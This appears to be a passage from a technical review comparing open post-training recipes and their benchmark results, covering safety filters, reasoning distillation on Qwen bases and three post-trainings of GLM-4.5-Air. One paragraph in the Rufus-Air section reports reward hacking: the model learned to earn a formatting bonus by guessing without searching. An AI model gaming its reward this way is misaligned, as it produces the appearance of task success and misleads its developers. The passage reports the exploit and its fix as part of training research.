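Without a filter, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered 55% of the Do-Anything-Now prompts and Tülu 3 8B answered 38%. If a hypothetical filter missed one in five of Llama's answers, users would see answers to 11% of the prompts. A model with a lower safety score can therefore be part of a safer system.

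Rao and colleagues found that adding their own classifier, WildGuard, as a filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%, and they report no over-refusal of harmless requests. Llama Guard may do less well, though later versions may be better than the two early ones they tested. Those two recognised plainly harmful prompts fairly well but struggled with disguised ones, which is also where Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is weakest.

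Meta's Llama Guard filter only partly excuses its models' lower scores. Anyone can use the same filter with Tülu 3 or Hermes 3, so testing the models alone treats all three equally. The filter was also available for Meta's 405B model, which scored ten points higher than the 70B. And people can download the weights and run the model without any filter, leaving only the refusals trained into it.

Nous Research goes further than Meta by leaving guardrails to the surrounding software, so Hermes 3's score of 57.9 at 70B is mostly intended. A company that generates attack prompts to test its own systems, or a novelist writing a violent scene, may prefer such a model. But other users have to supply the protection themselves, and the Do-Anything-Now result suggests that the model will contribute little once someone disguises a harmful request.

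## Open reasoning recipes on Qwen base models

Most of the Llama models compared so far answer immediately. In 2025, open teams increasingly trained models that reason at length first, as Hermes 4 can, and many started from Alibaba's Qwen base models. Two of the three cases below, OpenR1-Distill-7B and Nemotron-Cascade, are reasoning models. The third, Typhoon-S, is an ordinary assistant trained with on-policy distillation, which developers also use for reasoning. All three teams relied on teacher models whose post-training data is private, so the comparisons also raise the question of how independent an open recipe is.

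### Two ways to make a reasoning model

The simpler method, which Nous Research used for Hermes 4, is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reasoning traces, which are long worked solutions generated by a teacher such as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The traces include the teacher's mistakes and revisions. The team training the new model usually keeps only traces with a correct final answer.

The other way is to run RLVR directly on the base model, without any worked solutions. DeepSeek did this with its own DeepSeek-V3 base to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The model learned to reason, but its output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained the full R1 in four stages, which *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes: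 SFT on a few thousand readable examples, reinforcement learning, another round of SFT, and a second round of reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness.

DeepSeek used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer gets an advantage, which says how much better it did than the group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

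Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, and the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes an open-source system for this kind of training, proposed filtering out such prompts, and the Nemotron-Cascade team adopted the idea.

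None of the three open recipes runs RLVR on an untouched base. They all begin with SFT, as Tülu 3 did.

### OpenR1-Distill-7B and DeepSeek's own distilled model

DeepSeek did the proprietary post-training in this comparison. It trained a small Qwen model, made by Alibaba, on the outputs of R1 and released the result as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Hugging Face's Open R1 project tried to match that model using public data.

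Open R1 trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 verified traces from DeepSeek-R1, covering mathematics, code and science, according to its model card, *OpenR1 Distill 7B*. The team first changed a position-encoding setting so that it could train the model on texts of 32,000 tokens. It then ran SFT for five passes over the data on eight GPUs, with 128 examples per update, or at most about 13,700 updates. The recipe is fully open, since the team released the weights, data, code, settings and training logs. The model came out on 22 May 2025, according to Featherless' vendor listing, *OpenR1 Distill 7B* (2025).

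The evidence that DeepSeek started from the same checkpoint is weaker. Another vendor listing, Shopot's *deepseek r1 distill qwen 7b*, names Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the base of DeepSeek's model. Open R1's aim of replicating that model also suggests that the two share a base. The listing also reports a 131,072-token context window for DeepSeek's model, so the two teams probably extended the base differently before or during training.

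Hugging Face ran both models in one harness and averaged several answers to each question:

| Test | Answers per question | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 64 | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 | 4 | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (the hardest GPQA questions) | 8 | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (competitive programming) | 16 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Open R1 leads DeepSeek's model by less than half a problem out of 30 on AIME and by less than one question on GPQA. It trails by 4.5 points on MATH-500, which is about 2.5 standard errors even if we treat the two models' results as independent, so DeepSeek's model is probably better there.

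OpenR1-Distill-7B is level or slightly ahead on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but behind on MATH-500. This may be because Open R1 used the first three as development tests, checking them after every pass through the training data (with version 4 of LiveCodeBench). Tülu 3 showed a similar difference between its development and unseen suites. However, a single test is weak evidence, especially since it is not known whether MATH-500 was unseen.

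Overall, the public recipe came close to DeepSeek's private one. Because both models learned from DeepSeek-R1, the comparison shows that outsiders could select and use R1's solutions about as well as DeepSeek had. It is little evidence of whether they could have produced solutions of that quality themselves. The model card also reports no tests of instruction following or safety, and training on mathematics, code and science alone could well have left the model weak at both.

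### How a similar model breaks the comparison

Open R1 also released the similarly named OpenR1-Qwen-7B, which starts from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct. Alibaba had already post-trained that model, and Open R1 trained it further on a public mathematics dataset.

As with MagpieLM, the open recipe builds on an official one, so a lead over DeepSeek's model could come from Alibaba's private work as easily as from Open R1's data. Comparing the model with Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct would show how much the open data adds to the official version, which is useful to know but a different question.

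Mathematics variants cause a less obvious problem. Alibaba made Qwen2.5-Math-7B by training its general Qwen2.5-7B further on mathematics. OpenR1-Distill-7B started from the mathematics variant, but the family tree on its Hugging Face page lists Qwen2.5-7B as the base model, presumably because the tree shows the original ancestor. A reader who trusted the tree might compare OpenR1-Distill-7B with Alibaba's general Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They would then credit Open R1 with any lead in mathematics, even though part of it would come from the extra pretraining that only OpenR1-Distill-7B's base model had received.

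### Nemotron-Cascade and Qwen3 at 8B and 14B

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade models are a more direct test of Alibaba's own post-training. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) started from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base and compared the results with the official Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The 8B model can answer with or without long reasoning, as the official models can, while the 14B model always reasons. A third model, another 8B version, also always reasons. Its model card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron Cascade 8B Thinking*, confirms its base model and gives 8 December 2025 as the release date.

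The SFT data has more than 11 million samples, far more than Open R1's. About 4.7 million are solutions to mathematics problems and 2.8 million to programming problems. The team collected between 8 and 18 solutions per problem on average, so many share a prompt. DeepSeek-R1 and its update R1-0528 generated most of the reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 generated answers without reasoning, and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B generated examples of tool calls.

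The team then ran five stages of reinforcement learning, one after another, instead of mixing all the tasks together:

1. Human preferences (RLHF), about 800 steps. A reward model, trained on 82,000 pairs of better and worse answers, scored each response.
2. Instruction following, about 3,000 steps for the 8B model and 800 for the 14B model. A program checked constraints of the kind used in IFEval, and later those of IFTrain.
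3. Mathematics, with two or three rounds of 100 to 200 steps and a growing limit on answer length.
4. Code, on 9,800 problems. An answer earned a reward only if it passed every test case.
5. Software engineering, where the reward depended on how closely a repair matched the one a person had written.

The scores of the 8B model after each stage show where its gains came from. Arena-Hard is the chat test used for Magpie.

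| Test | Qwen3-8B | After SFT | After RLHF | After instruction following | After mathematics | After code | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 67.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 81.9 | 80.5 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 58.3 | 56.7 | 67.2 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 71.5 | 71.1 |
| IFEval | 85.0 | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.4 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 90.2 |
| Arena-Hard | 85.8 | 70.0 | 90.1 | 88.0 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 87.9 |

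After SFT, the open model already led on AIME but was slightly behind on code and far behind on instruction following and chat. Its lead on the other three tests therefore came entirely from reinforcement learning.

The largest gain in code came from RLHF, although the team had removed mathematics and competitive programming from that stage. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to shorter and less repetitive reasoning, which lets the model finish more problems within the length limit. RLHF also cut the IFEval score by 20.7 points. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that people tend to like, which don't always meet an exact word count. The next stage more than recovered the loss.

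The final models compare with Alibaba's as follows:

| Test | Nemotron-Cascade 8B | Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-Cascade 14B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 89.5 | 76.0 | 89.7 | 79.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 80.1 | 67.3 | 83.3 | 70.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.5 | 62.0 | 69.6 | 64.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 71.1 | 58.3 | 74.6 | 63.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 75.7 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
| Arena-Hard | 87.9 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 91.7 |
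| IFEval | 90.2 | 85.0 | 81.9 | 85.4 |
| IFBench | 40.8 | 34.4 | 41.7 | 33.7 |
| BFCL V3 (calling tools) | 64.4 | 68.1 | 67.5 | 70.4 |

NVIDIA's models are well ahead in mathematics and code at both sizes. Over the two years of AIME, the 8B model leads by about 13 points. If the two models' results on each problem have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error is about 5 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the lead.

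The evaluation setup is a more serious concern. Wang and colleagues used officially reported scores for Qwen3 wherever they existed, but ran their own models with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. The limit matters on AIME, where 15 to 20% of answers from small and medium-sized models after SFT were unfinished at 32,000 tokens. If Alibaba tested with a lower limit, some of NVIDIA's lead comes from the higher limit. Running Qwen3-8B with the same limit would settle this and take little compute.

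The teacher also gave NVIDIA an advantage. The number in R1-0528 stands for 28 May 2025, which was after Alibaba published its Qwen3 report, so Alibaba couldn't have used this teacher for the original Qwen3 models. The 14B model scored slightly higher than R1-0528 itself on LiveCodeBench v6 (74.6 to 73.3), so its training did more than reproduce the teacher's performance.

The instruction-following results are mixed. For models with two modes, the IFEval and IFBench rows report the better score. NVIDIA's 8B model scores 90.2 on IFEval without reasoning but 85.3 with it, about the same as Qwen3-8B's best score. The 14B model has only a reasoning mode and trails Qwen3-14B on IFEval by 3.5 points. Both NVIDIA models lead on IFBench, by 6.4 and 8.0 points (about 1.6 and 2 standard errors). IFBench is the more useful test here because the team trained on the constraints in IFEval and IFTrain but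 not on those in IFBench.

Alibaba's models are better at calling tools. NVIDIA included 310,000 tool conversations in SFT but had no reinforcement learning stage for this skill. The SFT mix also contained safety data, and the team wanted RLHF to make the models less harmful, but the main results include no safety test.

NVIDIA released the models, training data and evaluation code, and described the training in detail. It ran its reinforcement learning on verl, a public library, so other teams can reuse much of the recipe, though few could afford all of it. NVIDIA built the 2026 successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, on its own Nemotron-Nano-V3 base, so that model can't be used to compare NVIDIA's post-training with Alibaba's on the same base.

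### On-policy distillation in Typhoon-S

NVIDIA's recipe needs far more computing power than most teams have. In *Typhoon-S*, Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai (2026) looked for a recipe that an academic group could run. They work on Typhoon, SCB 10X's Thai language model project, and wanted a good general assistant that also handles Thai.

The team started from Qwen3-4B-Base and ran two passes of SFT on 340,000 examples. Of these, 200,000 came from the Tülu 3 SFT mix, 100,000 demonstrated tool use, and 40,000 were in Thai, with answers from a large Qwen3 model. The team then ran about 2,500 updates of on-policy distillation on 160,000 of the same examples. The 4B experiments took less than two days on four GPUs. The team released the code and datasets, along with an 8B assistant and a 4B legal model.

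On-policy distillation addresses a weakness of SFT. In SFT, the model always predicts the next token of a good answer, so it never practises continuing from its own mistakes. When it later makes an early slip in a long answer, it is in a situation it has not trained on. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself. The teacher then reads that answer and gives, at each position, its own probabilities for the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

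loss = average over positions of Σ p_teacher(token) · log[ p_teacher(token) / p_student(token) ]

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The loss at that position is about 0.18, and it falls to zero when the two sets match. SFT would have told the student only which single token came next, whereas here it also learns which alternatives are reasonable.

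The name is slightly misleading for Typhoon-S, because the student wrote the text in only a quarter of the training steps. In the rest, the teacher gave its probabilities for answers from the dataset. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai didn't test other proportions, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from training on the student's own text and how much from the richer signal in the teacher's probabilities.

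The official model in this comparison is Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. It appears once in the text as an 8B model, but the same scores appear elsewhere under the 4B name. It is from a later generation than the first Qwen3 releases, and it is not confirmed whether Alibaba trained it from the published Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Test | SFT only | SFT and distillation | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, English | 50.4 | 74.0 | 87.2 |
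| GPQA Diamond | 29.3 | 33.8 | 39.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 | 33.5 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| IFEval, English | 70.9 | 83.2 | 87.4 |
| IFEval, Thai | 73.4 | 76.0 | 79.7 |
| Answering in Thai without stray foreign text | 65.4 | 93.4 | 96.2 |
| Average of all 14 tests | 37.5 | 43.9 | 48.1 |

The official model is ahead overall, and distillation closes about 60% of the gap that remained after SFT. The printed averages slightly understate the official model's lead because they use the raw scores for the two MT-Bench results, although the team describes multiplying these by ten to match the scale of the other scores. With the multiplication, the lead grows from 4.1 points to 4.9. The GPQA gap is 11 of 198 questions and could be chance. The evaluation doesn't include AIME or a safety test.

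A version that uses fewer resources, in which the student receives only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, did nearly as well on average. Its score for clean Thai fell to 69.8, but it did slightly better on the other 13 tests taken together. The researchers suggest that a student needs the full list of tokens to learn rarer but acceptable words, which matters more in a language with less training data.

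The released 8B model, Typhoon-S-8B, was built on ThaiLLM-8B, which is Qwen3-8B-Base after further pretraining on 64 billion tokens of Thai, so comparing it with Qwen3-8B is not a same-base comparison. Typhoon-S-8B beats Qwen3-8B on a test of Thai knowledge, 67.1 to 63.7, but the extra pretraining alone could explain that. On LiveCodeBench it scores 33.5 to Qwen3-8B's 63.4. The original Qwen3 models reason at length unless users switch this off, so part of that gap may come from comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't.

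### How independent a model taught by Qwen can be

The teacher for the 8B model was Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai describe it as stronger than the teacher in the earlier 4B experiments, but they don't name the earlier teacher. It was probably also a Qwen3 model, because comparing probabilities token by token is simplest when both models use the same vocabulary. It could have been the official 4B model itself.

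Either way, the private data behind Alibaba's post-training shaped the teacher's probabilities, and the student learned from them. A high score after distillation therefore shows how much of Alibaba's result a small team can copy in two days, not that open data is as good as Alibaba's. Magpie has the same problem to a lesser degree, because it copied only the text that Meta's model wrote.

The SFT-only model better shows what the mostly open data achieved without token-level help, and it trails the official model by 10.6 points. It still isn't wholly independent of Alibaba, since a large Qwen3 model wrote the Thai answers. Nemotron-Cascade depends on Alibaba less, but still does through its tool-calling examples and its reward model, which started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

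However, Alibaba reportedly made its own small Qwen3 models by distilling larger ones, and Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai cite Alibaba's Qwen3 report among their sources for the method. If using a teacher counts against an open team, it should count against the official model too. The difference is that Alibaba paid to build its large teacher, while the open recipe works only as long as Alibaba, or another company with a comparable model, keeps publishing the weights.

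## Three post-trainings of GLM-4.5-Air-Base

GLM-4.5-Air-Base has 106 billion parameters, while the base models used for Nemotron-Cascade and Typhoon-S had at most 14 billion. Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) released its own post-trained version, GLM-4.5-Air, on 28 July 2025, and two outside companies have post-trained the base model since. Prime Intellect, which offers software and computing power for training models, released INTELLECT-3 in November 2025. Amazon described its recipe, Rufus-Air, in September 2026.

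Prime Intellect and Amazon each ran their own tests of the official model, GLM-4.5-Air, and their results for INTELLECT-3 conflict. INTELLECT-3 beats GLM-4.5-Air on every test in Prime Intellect's report but loses to it on 12 of the 20 tests Amazon ran.

### The base model and the official version

GLM-4.5-Air-Base is a mixture of experts. Most of its layers contain 128 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. The model therefore uses only about 12 billion of its parameters for each token, so it takes much less compute to train and run than a model of the same size that uses all of its parameters.

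*GLM-4.5* describes how Zhipu AI built the official version in two steps. The team first trained specialist models for reasoning, agent tasks and general chat. It then used them to generate millions of examples and trained the base model on those that passed a series of filters. Hard prompts helped most. Removing the half of the prompts with the shortest answers improved performance in mathematics and science by 2 to 4%, and generating four answers to each hard prompt added another 1 to 2%. The finished model can answer with or without long reasoning. Zhipu AI released its weights but not its post-training data.

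The published base probably already includes Zhipu AI's mid-training, which used synthetic reasoning and agent data and lengthened the training texts from 4,000 tokens to 128,000. Prime Intellect later trained the base on texts of up to 98,000 tokens and Amazon on texts of up to 128,000, and neither mentions having to extend the model's context window first. If the base does include mid-training, all three versions share it, so it can't explain the differences between them.

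### How Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3

*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid et al., 2025) describes two rounds of SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The first round used about 6 million public examples, totaling 217 billion tokens, with reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1-0528. Mathematics, code and science made up 94% of the tokens, and instruction following only 0.2%. The second round added tool use and software repair.

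The reinforcement learning covered mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 256 prompts, and programs or judge models scored them.

Long answers make this kind of training slow because a step normally has to wait for the slowest answer in the batch. Prime Intellect split the work across 60 machines with eight GPUs each. The model generated answers continuously on 44 machines, while the other 16 updated its weights. When an update was ready, the 44 machines loaded it mid-answer and continued generating the same answers. A step took about 1,500 seconds, less than half the time needed without mid-answer updates.

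With this method, parts of an answer may come from an older version of the model. The team discarded any answer that spanned more than eight versions. For every token in the remaining answers, it computed

k = probability in the training software / probability when the model wrote the token

and gave the token a weight of k if k lay between 0.5 and 5, or zero otherwise. If a token had a probability of 0.30 when written and the training software now gives it 0.06, k is 0.2 and the token drops out. The two probabilities can differ even when the weights are identical, because different software computes them. Senghaas and colleagues found that such mismatches could crash a run after several days.

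Prime Intellect describes INTELLECT-3 as a fully open recipe. The model card, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025), lists MIT and Apache 2.0 licences for the weights, training software and task environments, and the release post, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3*, lists the datasets as open too. An exact repeat would still be difficult, because the team adjusted the mix of tasks during the run to balance the model's skills and the technical report doesn't give the schedule of those changes.

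### INTELLECT-3 in its developer's own tests

Senghaas and colleagues tested the official model through Zhipu AI's own online service, with the sampling settings that Zhipu AI recommends.

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 6.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 6.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 69.3 | 61.5 | 7.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 74.4 | 73.3 | 1.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 14.6 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
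| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 8.0 |

The model card adds MATH-500, where both models are close to the maximum (98.1 and 97.8).

The leads on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam are small enough to be chance, and the six-point lead on AIME is less than two of the year's 30 problems. The LiveCodeBench lead is about 2.5 standard errors. Other measurements contradict the MMLU-Pro result most, although its 8-point gap over 12,000 questions is too large to be chance and seems to show a clear gain in general knowledge and reasoning.

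### The eight stages of Rufus-Air

Chang and colleagues at Amazon trained the model in eight stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint. In the table, the SFT row compares the model with the official version, and each other row gives the model's scores before and after that stage.

| Stage | What the model learns from | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. SFT | 9.01 million public examples | IFBench 57.8 (official 33.6), AIME 2025 90.8 (84.2), GPQA 68.2 (73.9) |
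| 2. Reasoning | Programs that check final answers | GPQA 68.2 to 73.5 |
| 3. Coding | Test cases | LiveCodeBench v6 68.6 to 75.9 |
| 4. Instruction following | Lists of conditions, checked by programs or a judge | IFBench 63.8 to 77.8; Multi-Challenge (instructions across several turns) 31.1 to 55.8 |
| 5. General agent | Programs that check the result of using tools | MCP-Atlas (tasks with real online tools) 35.0 to 42.8; Tau2-Bench retail (customer service) 74.0 to 83.8 |
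| 6. Coding agent | Test suites run after the agent's work | SWE-bench Verified (500 real software issues) 65.6 to 67.8; Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) 38.8 to 40.2 |
| 7. Search agent | A judge model's score for the final answer | BrowseComp (hard-to-find facts) 34.2 to 37.2; Seal-0 (conflicting search results) 48.6 to 54.0; HLE-Verified (checked questions from Humanity's Last Exam) 47.7 to 51.1 |
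| 8. RLHF | A reward model, with a penalty for length | Arena-Hard v2 hard prompts 83.1 to 89.1; creative writing 38.6 to 53.0 |

The order of the training stages depends on how easily the model can exploit each reward. A program that compares a number with the right answer is hard to exploit, so stages that use this kind of check come first. A reward model that scores open-ended prose is easier to exploit, so RLHF comes last, when it has less time to damage the model.

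One such exploit appeared in the search stage, where an early version of the reward included a small bonus for putting an answer in the required box. The model learned to earn the bonus by guessing without searching, so the team removed it and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward.

The same stage stopped dividing each advantage in GRPO by the standard deviation of the group. That division removes the size of the difference between good and bad answers. If 15 of 16 answers get the same score and one scores higher, its advantage is 3.75 whether it scored a full point more or only a tenth. A slightly inconsistent judge can easily produce a difference of a tenth, so the division turned noise into a strong signal. At successive checks on held-out questions, the model scored 55.8 to 64.8 without the division and 49.7 to 58.7 with it.

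In every stage from reasoning to search, the team also filtered prompts much as the Nemotron-Cascade team did, removing those the model already solved too often and, in most stages, those it never solved.

SFT produced much of the improvement. Before any reinforcement learning, the model already led the official version by 24 points on IFBench and 5 on IFEval, though it trailed by almost 6 on GPQA. The coding-agent stage, which ended when the available compute ran out, contributed the least. It raised the SWE-bench Verified score by 2.2 points, but the final model was back at 65.6.

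Amazon calls the recipe open and reproducible, and all 17 SFT datasets are public, although the terms of one forbid commercial use. The paper doesn't link to the Rufus-Air weights, the prompts for the later stages or Amazon's adapted training software, and it is unclear whether Amazon has published them elsewhere. If it hasn't, the recipe isn't fully open, and outsiders would have to retrain the model to check its scores.

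### All three models in Amazon's tests

Chang and colleagues evaluated all three post-trained versions of the base model in their own harness. In Tau2-Bench, another model plays the customer, and they used Claude Sonnet 5 for this. The Arena-Hard v2 score is the win rate against an old version of GPT-4, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | INTELLECT-3 | Rufus-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
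| IFBench | 33.6 | 29.3 | 76.9 |
| IFEval | 83.0 | 79.5 | 95.4 |
| Multi-Challenge | 36.0 | 36.5 | 65.8 |
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 55.0 | 54.6 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 60.3 | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 88.3 |
| AIME 2026 | 86.5 | 82.6 | 86.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 59.6 | 70.1 | 76.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.9 | 72.4 | 75.6 |
| FrontierScience, olympiad problems | 48.1 | 54.3 | 54.6 |
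| FrontierScience, research problems | 28.2 | 28.9 | 35.1 |
| Tau2-Bench, retail | 80.7 | 75.7 | 85.3 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline | 77.0 | 76.0 | 84.0 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom | 32.7 | 40.8 | 93.0 |
| MCP-Atlas | 35.9 | 26.0 | 45.3 |
| BrowseComp | 22.7 | 12.3 | 37.1 |
| Seal-0 | 33.3 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| HLE-Verified | 20.2 | 27.2 | 51.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 24.7 | 25.8 | 42.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.6 | 46.0 | 65.6 |

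The official model beats INTELLECT-3 on 12 rows and loses on eight, but its average is only 0.8 points higher. Several of the 12 wins could easily be due to chance, including those on AIME 2025 (0.4 points), the hard prompts (0.4) and GPQA (1.5). Its leads on IFEval and SWE-bench Verified are each about 1.5 standard errors. The official model is clearly better on MCP-Atlas and BrowseComp, while INTELLECT-3 is clearly better on LiveCodeBench.

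The count also depends on which model plays the customer in Tau2-Bench. The official model leads INTELLECT-3 in retail by 5.0 points when Claude Sonnet 5 is the customer. It trails by 11.4 with the older Claude Sonnet 4, because the official model's score drops from 80.7 to 57.0. If Amazon had used Sonnet 4, the official model would have won 11 rows and lost nine.

In Amazon's table, INTELLECT-3 and the official model appear about level overall, with different strengths. These differences fit INTELLECT-3's training data, which was nearly all mathematics, code and science. None of its reinforcement learning tasks targeted instruction following. Its low scores on agent tests are harder to interpret because Prime Intellect trained the model for web research and software repair but published no scores on either to compare with Amazon's.

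### Four sets of scores for the same official model

Prime Intellect and Amazon both tested INTELLECT-3 and the official model on AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench v6 and GPQA. Amazon's scores for INTELLECT-3 are 4.2 points lower than Prime Intellect's on AIME, 2.0 lower on GPQA and 0.8 higher on LiveCodeBench. Its scores for the official model are 2.2 points higher on AIME, 0.6 higher on GPQA and 1.9 lower on LiveCodeBench. As a result, INTELLECT-3 leads by 6 points on AIME in Prime Intellect's tests but ties with the official model in Amazon's.

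Chance explains only part of INTELLECT-3's AIME drop from 88.0 to 83.8, which more likely comes from different settings, such as the limit on answer length. The small number of problems matters for predicting performance on new problems, but both teams tested the same model on the same 30. They averaged 32 answers to each problem, so the standard error from sampling the answers is only a little over one point.

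Two further sets of scores exist for the official model, one published by Zhipu AI and one from tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company. The Artificial Analysis scores for AIME 2024 and MMLU-Pro come from LLMBase, a secondary listing of the model. LLMBase labels the AIME 2024 score only "AIME", but it has a separate entry for AIME 2025.

| GLM-4.5-Air on | Prime Intellect | Amazon | Artificial Analysis | Zhipu AI |
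|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 84.6 | no score | 67.3 | 89.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 82.0 | 84.2 | 80.7 | no score |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.5 | 59.6 | 68.4 | 70.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3 | 73.9 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 13.3 | no score | 7.0 | 10.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.9 | no score | 81.5 | 81.4 |

Zhipu AI and Artificial Analysis report nearly identical MMLU-Pro scores for GLM-4.5-Air, while Prime Intellect reports a score about 7.5 points lower. INTELLECT-3 leads GLM-4.5-Air by 8.0 points using Prime Intellect's score, but by about half a point using either of the others.

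The answer format probably isn't the cause. Prime Intellect's scoring program accepts only the right letter in a box, but its GPQA test uses the same rule, and there the official model scored exactly what Artificial Analysis measured. The problem also doesn't seem specific to Zhipu AI's model. Prime Intellect measured 75.3 for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on MMLU-Pro, while Zhipu AI's published comparison gives 84.9. Something in this test, such as counting failed requests as wrong answers, may have lowered the scores of models that Prime Intellect reached through online services. The test code is public, so others can look for the cause.

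Senghaas and colleagues also mixed two sources in this column, measuring GLM-4.5-Air themselves but taking the larger GLM-4.5's score of 83.5 from Artificial Analysis. In the column, the larger model scores 9.6 points higher, but the two models' Artificial Analysis scores are only 2.0 points apart. The technical report marks the borrowed score with an asterisk, but the table on the model card does not.

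Zhipu AI reported a LiveCodeBench score of 70.7 for the official model on problems from July 2024 to January 2025, while Prime Intellect reported 61.5 on problems from August 2024 to May 2025. Artificial Analysis may also have used an earlier set of problems. On the later set, Prime Intellect and Amazon both found the official model near 60 and INTELLECT-3 near 70. This lead is INTELLECT-3's best-supported result because Amazon, a competitor, reproduced it.

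On Humanity's Last Exam, Prime Intellect's figure for the official model is higher than Zhipu AI's own, which is evidence that Prime Intellect does not generally understate its competitor's scores. Still, the choice of baseline greatly affects INTELLECT-3's lead, which averages 4.9 points with Prime Intellect's baseline and 0.8 with Zhipu AI's over the five tests for which both published scores. The first average may include a faulty MMLU-Pro run, and the second compares scores from different harnesses. An Artificial Analysis score for INTELLECT-3 would help, but a brief search found none.

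### How much of Rufus-Air's lead the recipe explains

Rufus-Air beats the official model on 19 of 20 rows, by 16.3 points on average. Its leads on GPQA (1.7 points) and the two years of AIME (4.1 and 0.2 points) could be due to chance, but most of the others are too large for that. The lead on SWE-bench Verified, for example, is nearly five standard errors.

Some of Rufus-Air's leads shrink when the official model's scores come from other sources, but none reverse. Artificial Analysis gives the official model 37.6 on IFBench and 46.5 on Tau2-Bench telecom, while Amazon gives it 33.6 and 32.7. With the Artificial Analysis scores, Rufus-Air would still lead by 39.3 and 46.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, Dataconomy lists the official model at 57.6 rather than Amazon's 50.6, which would roughly halve Rufus-Air's lead, to 8 points. The Dataconomy score is weak evidence, because the page credits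 all its scores to Artificial Analysis but seems to include some of Zhipu AI's own.

A more serious concern is that Amazon mostly ran the agent tests in the harness it had used for training. Rufus-Air had practised with these tools and this way of running a task, while the official model met them for the first time. Scores from before each agent stage give some idea of how much this matters:

| Test | GLM-4.5-Air | Rufus-Air before the matching stage | Rufus-Air after it |
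|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 35.9 | 35.0 | 42.8 |
| Tau2-Bench retail (customer played by Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 74.8 | 74.0 | 83.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 50.6 | 65.6 | 67.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 24.7 | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| BrowseComp | 22.7 | 34.2 | 37.2 |
| Seal-0 | 33.3 | 48.6 | 54.0 |
| HLE-Verified | 20.2 | 47.7 | 51.1 |

On MCP-Atlas and the retail test, Rufus-Air scored about the same as the official model until it trained in Amazon's tool environments, so part of its lead on those tests could come from familiarity with the harness. On the coding and search tests, Rufus-Air had most of its lead before the matching training stage began. That early lead probably comes from SFT, where records of coding agents at work made up a fifth of the training tokens, though Amazon didn't test the SFT checkpoint on these tasks.

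The search tests are fairer in another way, because Amazon ran them with a search service that the model had never used in training. Rufus-Air may do better because it read far more of the sources on BrowseComp. In the records of these runs, it ran about two searches for every page it opened, while the official model ran about six and so relied mostly on the short excerpts in the search results.

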